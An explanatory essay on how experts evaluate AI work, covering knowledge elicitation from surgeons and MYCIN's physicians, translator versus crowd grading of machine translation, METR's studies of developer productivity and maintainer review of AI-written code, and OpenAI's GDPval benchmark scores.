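Observation reveals things that people don't report, such as interruptions, improvised tools and help from colleagues. It can't show why someone made a choice, so researchers usually combine it with interviews. For *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams*, researchers read documents on a type of spinal surgery, watched ten operations, interviewed five surgeons, four nurses and four anaesthetists, and took the results to a panel of experts. They divided the operation into six main steps, which together contained 21 smaller steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anaesthetists. Interviewing only the surgeon could have missed many of the nurses' and anaesthetists' steps.

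The last method is to give the specialist a flawed draft and ask for corrections. Cohen and Axline corrected MYCIN in this way whenever they saw how it had handled a case. The draft can be a set of rules, a diagnosis or a finished document. The specialist marks what is wrong, the interviewer asks why, and someone revises the draft and tries it on a new case.

### How much experts leave out

In a 2008 review of cognitive task analysis, Richard Clark, David Feldon and colleagues argued that experts leave out much of what they do when they explain it, because long practice has made it automatic. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Carla Pugh and colleagues measured such omissions by asking ten trauma surgeons how to insert an emergency shunt, a tube that carries blood past a damaged artery. Four described the procedure from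 memory, five did so with instruments and visual aids, and one went through a cognitive task analysis interview. Those who worked from memory left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. The interview produced a more complete description, but one surgeon is too few to show how large the advantage usually is.

Maura Sullivan, Kenneth Yates and colleagues (2014) used a stronger design in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*. They filmed three surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the neck to let a patient breathe, and later interviewed them about it. They also interviewed three other surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. While teaching, the first three surgeons left out an average of 51 per cent of the actions, 71 per cent of the points of clinical knowledge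 and 73 per cent of the decisions. In their interviews, they described 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent after the interviewer's questions.

Prompting recovered a good deal, but a typical surgeon's account still left out about a third of the list. This may be why researchers rarely rely on one expert. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a review of studies that used the method for teaching, found seven articles that reported how the researchers had drawn out experts' knowledge. In all seven, they had interviewed more than one expert.

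The percentages are rough because they depend on how finely the researchers divided the procedure and on a reference list that came from the same kind of interview they were testing. Surgeons may also skip a step when teaching because the trainee can see it. Still, the surgeons left out most of the decisions, which are the hardest part for a trainee or programmer to work out by watching.

### Unable, unaware or unwilling

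Specialists omit knowledge for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Klein's lieutenant could not at first say what had alarmed him, and detailed questions helped. The MYCIN specialists could have said that men don't get pregnant, but had no reason to think a listener needed to be told. A worked example exposes this kind of omission because the resulting mistake is obvious. Questions and examples help much less when the specialist is unwilling, as employees may be when they withhold know-how from a workplace AI. Changing the specialist's incentives, as the bonus in Sialkot did, is then the better remedy.

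These omissions can look identical from outside. Cohen and Axline had joined the project as partners and had no obvious reason to hold anything back, so the gaps in what they said are fairly good evidence of inability or oversight. The same gaps would be much harder to interpret in an interview with someone about to lose their job. An engineer could give that person a draft containing a mistake that any competent colleague would notice. If they pass it without comment, ignorance of their own methods is unlikely to be the reason, though carelessness could be.

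Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who began studying expert-system laboratories in 1986, argued in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) that the engineers were also at fault because their idea of knowledge was too narrow. They treated it as something fixed inside one expert's head that they could extract by talking. They seldom watched the expert at work, so they mistook the expert's description of the job for the job itself. They often missed social knowledge, such as whom a doctor asks for help or which rules everyone on a ward quietly ignores. Forsythe found that the engineers described their own jobs just as narrowly, counting programming as real work and tending to leave out the meetings, messages and favours that took up much of their day.

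Forsythe's criticism fits MYCIN in part. The weekly meetings used real charts, but they took place away from the patients and from the doctors meant to use the program. Engineers who had followed those doctors for a week would probably have seen that none of them had half an hour to spare for typing. The team learned from this, and one of its first tasks for ONCOCIN, a later program that advised on cancer drugs, was to study how information moved through the clinic. Doctors there began using ONCOCIN in 1981 and needed only five to seven minutes at the terminal. Forsythe's objection to interviews is harder to test, because she did not build a system from her own observations for comparison.

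### Learning from an expert's corrections

The MYCIN team concluded in *Major Lessons from This Work* that experts can criticise a set of rules more easily when looking at a specific case than in the abstract. In an interview, experts have to recall their standards without an example, but when they see a bad answer they only have to notice that something is wrong. The answer can also break a rule they have never had to state because no human colleague would break it. Physicians who write rubrics for medical AI before they have seen its mistakes face the same difficulty.

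Language models make this method faster, because they can produce a complete draft of almost any document within seconds. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models grade the models' outputs. The participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and they reinterpreted existing ones. The researchers called this "criteria drift". The study was small, and its participants were software practitioners rather than doctors or lawyers, but it supports the idea that people discover some of their standards by judging. An evaluator's early grades may therefore follow different standards from the later ones, so a developer may need to have the first batch graded again.

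Goldfarb and colleagues build on the same idea when they ask specialists about real AI outputs. A fair test would give similar specialists either an interview or a set of flawed drafts for the same length of time, then compare how well the resulting criteria predict new expert verdicts. It should also check whether experts reviewing drafts overlook omissions. Experts react to what is on the page, so they may approve a fluent memo that never mentions a deadline because nothing in it looks wrong. Yu and colleagues' graders were partly protected against this because they had to choose their own treatment before grading the ten prescriptions.

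A newer approach draws on experts' decisions rather than their explanations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that language models can infer tacit knowledge from these decisions, put it into words, and help pass it on to novices. This could ease the bottleneck where organisations already keep records of decisions, as hospitals and banks do. However, an explanation that predicts an expert's choices may not be the expert's real reason, and the records include mistaken decisions. The method also weakens the bargaining position of workers who would rather not explain their jobs, since an employer with enough records of their decisions may no longer need to ask.

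## Translators grading machine translation

Machine translation systems learn from existing human translations, which record enough of translators' decisions that developers don't have to interview translators about how they work. But developers still need people to judge the results. A 1966 American report set out a way to rate machine translations, and the yearly competition now called the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has collected human ratings since 2006.

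For much of that time, the graders weren't translators. According to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), the researchers who entered the competition in WMT's first decade also supplied the ratings. Later, WMT relied on a mix of researchers and crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. In 2018, a claim by Microsoft started a dispute over whether such graders were good enough.

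### Microsoft's claim of human parity

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that Microsoft's system translated Chinese news as well as professionals did. The graders were bilingual crowd workers, 15 in each round. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, without the rest of the article, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers included some deliberately damaged translations to catch careless graders.

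Microsoft's best system scored 69.0, compared with 68.5 for a human translation that the company had commissioned and 62.1 for WMT's human translation of the same articles. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the human and machine scores. They pointed out that parity does not mean the machine makes no errors, or that it would do as well on other texts or languages.

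Under this definition, poor graders make parity easier to reach, because their random mistakes hide real differences and a test that finds no difference counts as a success for the machine.

### The re-tests of 2018

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk gave eight professional translators the same human and machine translations. Four saw the Chinese text and chose the translation that better expressed its meaning. The other four saw only the translations and chose the better English. Both groups judged whole articles as well as single sentences, and could call a tie.

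| Question | What graders saw | Verdicts for the human translation, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| Which better expresses the meaning? | Single sentences | 86 of 189 (46%) |
| Which better expresses the meaning? | Whole articles | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Which is better English? | Single sentences | 106 of 172 (62%) |
| Which is better English? | Whole articles | 99 of 143 (69%) |

The first result could easily be chance, but the other three are statistically significant. Graders who read whole articles could see errors that they could not see in a single sentence. One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translated each sentence separately and gave the app three different names, one of them "Twitter Move Car".

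Microsoft had asked crowd workers to judge how well the translations conveyed meaning. On the same question, professionals did not prefer the human translation when they saw single sentences, but they did when they saw the whole article. They preferred the English of the human translation even in single sentences, but no crowd workers had judged the English, so this result doesn't show that expertise made the difference.

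Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, also found that half of the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English news. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Toral and colleagues re-analysed Microsoft's ratings using only sentences first written in Chinese, and found that the crowd workers had rated the human translation significantly higher than the machine translation.

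In a new test, two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers with no translation qualifications ranked three translations of each sentence, one human, one from Microsoft and one from Google. They could see the Chinese sentences before and after it. On articles first written in Chinese, the professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's on the study's ranking scale. The non-professionals put it 0.38 points ahead, which was not statistically significant. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.254 among the professionals and 0.130 among the non-professionals.

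Expertise seemed to matter when graders could see the surrounding text. But Toral and colleagues had only two professionals, one of them a native English speaker, and three non-professionals, all native Chinese speakers. Läubli and colleagues suspected that native speakers of the original language are more forgiving of literal translations, which machines tend to produce, so the difference between the two groups may come partly from their first languages. The evidence is stronger that the choice of texts and the missing context helped Microsoft's system.

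### How error marking works

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that came out of two European research projects, requires graders to mark each error instead of stating a preference. In the version Freitag and colleagues used, the grader reads a translated passage alongside the original and highlights up to five errors in each segment, usually a sentence. The grader then gives each error a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a severity.

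A major error counts for 5 penalty points and a minor one for 1, except that minor punctuation errors count for only 0.1. Matters of taste carry no penalty. A segment too garbled for the grader to pick out separate errors gets 25 points. The researchers add up the points for each segment and average the totals across graders, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a system translates the German sentence "Die Ärztin verschob den Termin auf Dienstag." as "The doctor moved the date to Thursday", with no full stop. The German means "The doctor moved the appointment to Tuesday."

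| Error | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" | Accuracy | Major | 5 |
| "date" instead of "appointment" | Terminology | Minor | 1 |
| Missing full stop | Fluency (punctuation) | Minor | 0.1 |
| **Total** | | | **6.1** |

Another grader might treat "date" as a matter of taste and give 5.1, which would make the average 5.6. The two graders could disagree about "date", but anyone who reads German can confirm that the day is wrong. Punctuation errors can also be major. Leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" counts for the full 5 points because it changes the meaning.

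Freitag and colleagues chose the weights partly for practical reasons. They tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking of systems with clear differences between them.

### Professionals and crowd workers rank the same translations

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to re-grade translations from WMT's 2020 competition. For each of two language pairs, six professional translators marked errors in ten anonymous versions of the same texts, shown in random order. In both pairs, the human translations had the fewest penalty points. From English to German, the three human versions averaged 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 points per segment, and the best machine system averaged 2.02.

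WMT's original graders had ranked the same work very differently. They ranked one of the three human German translations last out of ten. The Chinese–English graders, who were crowd workers, ranked the human translation last out of nine. But WMT had also used a different scale, and its Chinese–English graders had compared each translation with an English reference instead of the Chinese original.

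A further experiment separated the effect of the grader from the effect of the method. Crowd workers and a different group of six professionals rated the translations on the same scale, from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. These are some of the English–German averages:

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human version | 5.31 | 5.16 | −0.15 |
| Second human version | 5.20 | 4.90 | −0.30 |
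| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | −0.72 |
| Best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | −1.16 |
| Weakest machine | 4.85 | 3.32 | −1.53 |

Linguists made the paraphrase by rewording an existing translation as much as they could. Crowd workers rated it below the best machine translation, but professionals rated it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers favour literal translations because these are easier to check. The professionals' ranking on this simple scale was close to the MQM ranking, so most of the change probably came from who graded, not from the error marking.

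### Harsher or more accurate?

The professionals gave every translation a lower mark than the crowd workers did, but they took ten times as much off the weakest machine version as off the best human one. Harshness alone would have lowered every mark by roughly the same amount and left the ranking unchanged. Either the professionals noticed faults that crowd workers missed, or they recognised machine output and marked it down. The translations were anonymous, which makes the second explanation less likely, but an experienced translator may still recognise a machine's style. Putting false "human" and "machine" labels on the same text would test this more directly.

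Translators' grades are easier to trust when other people can confirm the errors. A biased grader can call any sentence awkward but can't easily invent a wrong date. In the study by Freitag and colleagues, most major errors were mistranslations, and counting only major errors, or only accuracy errors, gave almost the same ranking as counting all errors. The professionals' preference for human work was therefore not mainly about style.

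An accurate grader should also be equally strict with human translations. The professionals grading Chinese-to-English translations deducted more points from human translators than from machines for omissions (0.65 points per segment against 0.51) and additions (0.11 against 0.03). Toral and colleagues give an example involving a loft in downtown Los Angeles. The human translator wrote "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA", which omits the loft. Both professionals ranked this below Microsoft's version, while one of the three non-professionals judged the two equally good. This suggests that the professionals were not simply protecting human work, although they may have mistaken the clumsy sentence for a machine's.

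Agreement between graders is weaker evidence, because people who share a bias will also agree. It was also low among the professionals in the study by Läubli and colleagues, at between 0.13 and 0.32 after correction for chance, a range that includes the MYCIN graders' 0.18. Translators also differ in strictness. In the MQM study, the strictest of the six Chinese–English graders deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment, and the most lenient deducted 3.50. This didn't favour any system, because each grader marked all ten versions of the same documents. The difference in strictness would have been a serious problem if different people had graded different systems, or if a system had needed a fixed score to pass.

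None of these studies reports what the graders thought about automation, so we cannot tell whether the translators who felt most threatened gave machine translations the lowest marks. Many translators have had reason to feel threatened. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work because of generative AI, and 43 per cent said it had reduced the value of their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to answer, but the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) also found that translators' employment grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more.

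### The 2025 competition

By 2025, graders often rated machine translations above human ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human grading for 16 language pairs. In most pairs, graders marked major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then gave each passage a score from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 pairs, while the human translation was there in six of the 15 pairs that had one.

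The graders were professional translators in four of those 15 language pairs and a mix of translators and linguists in two. The human translation reached the top group in five of these six pairs, but in only one of the other nine, where the graders were mostly students, researchers, annotators and successful workers from an online platform. This fits the earlier finding that professionals see more of the difference between human and machine work, but it could also reflect a bias towards their own profession. Differences between the language pairs may matter more than either, since machines handle some languages much better than others and different agencies supplied the human translations.

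Microsoft provided the same kind of professional graders for Japanese and Chinese. The Japanese graders ranked the human translation first, with 89.2 points to Gemini's 85.8, but the Chinese graders ranked ten machine systems above the human translation. Loyalty to human translators therefore doesn't explain all of the results.

Even the Japanese result may not be reliable. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators regrade a selection of the same English–Japanese material. When they saw three translations side by side, they gave Gemini 83.2, another machine system 82.6 and the human translation 81.3. When they saw one translation at a time, the human translation ranked fifth out of ten. Showing three at once cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and reduced disagreement, but two graders still differed by an average of 17 points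 on the same translation. This difference is far larger than the gap between the human translation and the best machine translation, so small differences in rank mean little without many ratings.

Kocmi and colleagues also report that a machine translation researcher with experience as a human translator checked the English–Serbian grading, which four workers from the online platform had done. The graders had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian, marked some correct passages as errors, and marked whole passages as wrong for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Yet their scores had a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.28 for the Japanese professionals. Correlations are hard to compare across languages, because graders agree more easily when some systems are terrible, but the Serbian case shows that graders can agree with each other and still be inaccurate.

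The researcher then graded 40 documents again, in nine versions each. Gemini still beat the human translation, but the human translation was now about level with two machine systems that the official ranking had placed above it. One person's grading can't settle the order, but it suggests that the official graders had underrated the human translation.

WMT's graders could also have a financial conflict of interest. Employees of the AI company Cohere graded English–Italian, where three of Cohere's own systems competed and came fifth, seventh and fifteenth. The best of them also came fifth in English–Czech, where a university provided the graders, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

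### Automated graders

Having professionals grade every system is too expensive, so in 2025 WMT used automated graders to choose about 18 systems per language pair for people to judge. For most pairs, the automatic ranking combined two language models with three smaller models trained to predict human ratings. Crowd workers are cheaper than professionals, but Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that some automated graders matched professionals' rankings more closely than crowd workers did.

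But developers can train a system to score well with an automated grader. The automatic ranking put one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one of the language pairs. Human graders usually ranked it lower, and in Estonian they gave it 70.3 points and Gemini 78.8. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this was because its developers had used similar automated graders as a reward in training. When the organisers released the automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they had already warned of a bias towards systems that use automated graders to choose among their own drafts, and said that the human ranking would replace the automatic one.

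Developers have continued to build automated graders into their systems. For their entry in the 2026 competition, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several translations of each passage. Language models then compared the translations in pairs and voted for the best. On the 2025 test texts, this worked clearly better than scoring each translation separately.

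Human scores remain the standard for judging automated graders. WMT (2026) ranks the graders in its 2026 contest by how closely their scores follow those of people using the side-by-side method that Zouhar and colleagues tested. The organisers' October report on that contest, which *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites, is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

The reference translations for that contest are now machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed. They therefore can't show whether graders are more lenient when a person wrote the translation from scratch.

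## Software developers judging AI-written code

Code, unlike a translation, can be checked easily with automatic tests, but these tests can't show whether working code is good enough to add to a project or whether AI saves programmers time. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has asked experienced programmers to judge both.

### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared AI's measured effect on programmers' productivity with the programmers' own estimates. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

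Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported how long they had spent on each, including any corrections after a colleague's review. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

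effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The tasks done with AI took 34 per cent longer, but by chance they were also slightly harder. Adjusted for difficulty, the estimated slowdown was 19 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
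| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.59 with the actual times for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, perhaps because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings show that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort, which they may have mistaken for less time.

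Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and complicated. The AI was also unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions) and lacked tacit knowledge about the projects. The slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date, and even those tools might well have saved time for someone starting a small project from scratch. The error in the developers' estimates may outlast those tools, because better tools don't make it easier to guess how long a task would have taken without them.

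### A mistake in the AI's favour

The developers overstated what the AI could do, even though the threat of losing their jobs should lead workers to understate it, as the cutters in Sialkot did with the new die. Anyone who had raised the developers' estimates to correct for suspected job protection would have ended up even further from the truth.

The developers' overestimate more likely came from a general belief in early 2025 that AI made programming faster than from self-interest in favor of AI. Weeks of using the tools did little to correct that belief. Academic economists, who had no programming jobs to protect and could earn up to $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast, overestimated the AI by more than the developers did.

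The trial is a weak test of whether the threat of replacement biases evaluators, though. The developers were estimating how much a tool helped them, and no employer was going to replace them based on the answer. People who felt threatened by AI may also have been less likely to volunteer. The result shows that honest errors can be large and can run against the evaluator's interest, but programmers might still be biased when their jobs depend on the evaluation.

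### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as more developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a programming task with little supervision. METR (2026) reported the results in February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones had worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

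METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put people off too. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI.

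Leaving out those tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time for three of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then cuts the total from 100 hours to 85, a saving of 15 per cent. If the developer submits only the seven tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found some support for this explanation. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 12 per cent where developers had expected it to save substantial time, compared with 6 per cent overall, so developers seem to have had some idea of where it would help. But refusing to work without AI is evidence of confidence in it, or perhaps of lost practice at working unaided, and the developers in the first trial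 had also been confident.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, avoids both kinds of selection. Every participant got the same task, making a program that trains an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Nobody had to give up AI or estimate its value. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the design compares two models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

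### What programmers report in surveys

Surveys cost less than trials but rely on workers' own estimates, which proved wrong in 2025. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in several ways how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

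Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher may use AI to build a data display in an hour that would otherwise have taken days. The work is much faster, but the gain in value is small if the display was never worth days of work.

METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew from the 2025 trial that people overestimate AI and were therefore more cautious. METR can't tell whether its staff were closer to the truth or had overcorrected.

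Such estimates also appear in safety assessments. In the section of a risk report on AI speeding up AI research, Anthropic used a survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

### Maintainers reviewing code that passes its tests

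Judging code is easier in one respect than judging how much time AI saves, because the reviewer can look at the code and doesn't have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 38 per cent of attempts, the agent's code passed the tests that the projects' own developers had written. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

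All four changes that had passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting faults, and one did not do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original developers to do one of these tasks from scratch. But the sample was only four changes. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written them, and they did not maintain the projects themselves.

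In March, METR (2026) published a larger study that dealt with most of these weaknesses. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades code with automated tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged.

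The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those human-written changes, so METR counted a 68 per cent acceptance rate as a score of 100 per cent. If the maintainers would merge 34 per cent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50 per cent. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted maintainer scores, compared with a gap of 35 points before the adjustment. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests.

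That figure is uncertain because the sample included only 47 human-written changes. Given sampling error, their true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent. At those limits, the model in the example would score 62 and 42 per cent. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each change they rejected. Some changes had bugs or did not solve the problem, some broke other parts of the project, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Tests are supposed to catch bugs and breakages, so the maintainers were finding faults the tests had missed as well as applying standards the tests didn't cover. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models in that area.

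Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that is equally valid. This seems to have been rare in METR's study. Maintainers looked at a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found valid solutions for only one task.

### How fair the review was

METR told the maintainers that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. This blinding was incomplete, because a maintainer might have remembered a change the project had already merged or recognised an AI's style. Either could have widened the gap between human and AI scores, and a maintainer who resented AI could have rejected changes they correctly guessed were AI-written. But resentment can't explain why the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes.

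The comparison also favoured the human-written changes because they had usually been reviewed and corrected before the projects merged them, while the AI had one attempt and no feedback. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. METR staff had found this fault in all four passing changes in 2025. The maintainers also earned a bonus if other reviewers rated their work highly, which may have encouraged them to look for small faults in both human and AI code.

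The tests gave a misleading picture of whether a project could use the code as it stood. The study is weaker evidence about whether AI can write acceptable code, and METR does not conclude that it cannot. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems, and the newest model it tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now several generations old.

### Faults or local taste?

A critic could say that many of these rejections reflect the habits of particular projects. In one task from the 2025 comparison, the agent wrote a function that cuts a section out of a text. The function was longer than the human version, repeated work that an existing function could have done, and included unnecessary checks, but it behaved exactly the same. METR also acknowledges that large, mature projects enforce stricter standards than most software needs, and that future AI systems may be able to work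 with code that people would find untidy.

Maintainers can reply that they have to live with the code. If two functions do the same job, a later developer may fix a bug in one and miss it in the other. Judging what the code should do can also require knowledge of the project. In another task, the agent's function skipped empty places in a list and the human version did not, and METR's reviewer was unsure which was right. A maintainer would have been more likely to know.

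METR's larger study partially tests the objection. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and they put about 85 per cent of the human-written changes at least 80 per cent of the way there. Many of the rejected human-written changes therefore needed only finishing touches, where taste probably matters most. But when METR counted every change above the 80 per cent mark as a success, the AI models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests, so differences over finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

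Reviewers in companies also seem to find more to correct when AI writes the code. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, programmers produced code faster, but reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers may have been stricter because they knew or suspected AI had written the code, so the records can't show how many corrections were necessary. The extra review still takes up some of the time AI saves, and programmers who estimate only their own speed will miss this because their colleagues do the reviewing.

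## GDPval: professionals from 44 occupations compare AI and human work

The maintainers in METR's study judged only code. OpenAI asked experts in 44 occupations to judge the AI's work for GDPval, its test of AI on professional tasks.

### From recruitment to score

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total earnings, provided that at least 60 per cent of the work was digital. They used OpenAI's own model, GPT-4o, to classify tasks as digital or not. The final list of 44 occupations includes lawyers, nurses, pharmacists, film editors and concierges. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

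The experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and averaged 14. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10 per cent of applicants got to write tasks. Each task came from the expert's own work and consisted of a request, often with files attached, and the finished product. The work took a professional seven hours on average and up to several weeks. OpenAI's models flagged possible problems, such as a task that looked too easy, but people made the decisions. Each task went through an average of five human reviews.

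This produced 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues used these for the main scores. Each AI model did each of these tasks three times, and three experts from the occupation compared each attempt with the human version, without labels showing which was which. A model's score is therefore based on 220 × 3 × 3, or 1,980, comparisons. Each comparison took more than an hour, so scoring one model would take one person about a year of full-time work.

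### Scores since 2025

In the first results, the best of the seven models was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Experts judged its work as good as or better than the human version in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. On a poster for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that several models had since passed 50 per cent and that the best had reached about 74 per cent. The best was probably GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 74.1 per cent according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*.

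OpenAI has since published higher scores. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported 83.0 per cent for that model in March 2026. In April, *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the results tables list these figures only as "wins or ties", without identifying the graders, so the 74 per cent is the latest score that clearly rests on experts' comparisons.

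Other organisations use AI models to grade GDPval tasks, and their scores measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs a version called GDPval-AA. It reports Elo ratings, which come from chess and rank competitors against one another. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the grader would pick the older model's work about 56 per cent of the time.

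*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used an automated grader to mark GDPval work against expert-written rubrics. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon earned 88.1 per cent of the points. This score can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 84.9 per cent, which comes from comparisons with human work, because a report could earn 88 per cent of the points and still lose to the human version every time.

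| Model | Result on GDPval tasks | What it measures | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Wins or ties against professionals | Experts |
| Best model on the 2026 poster | About 74% | Wins or ties against professionals | Experts |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Wins or ties against professionals | Not stated with the score |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Wins or ties against professionals | Not stated with the score |
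| GPT-6 Astra | About 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol | Rank among AI models | AI model |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 88.1% | Share of rubric points | AI model |

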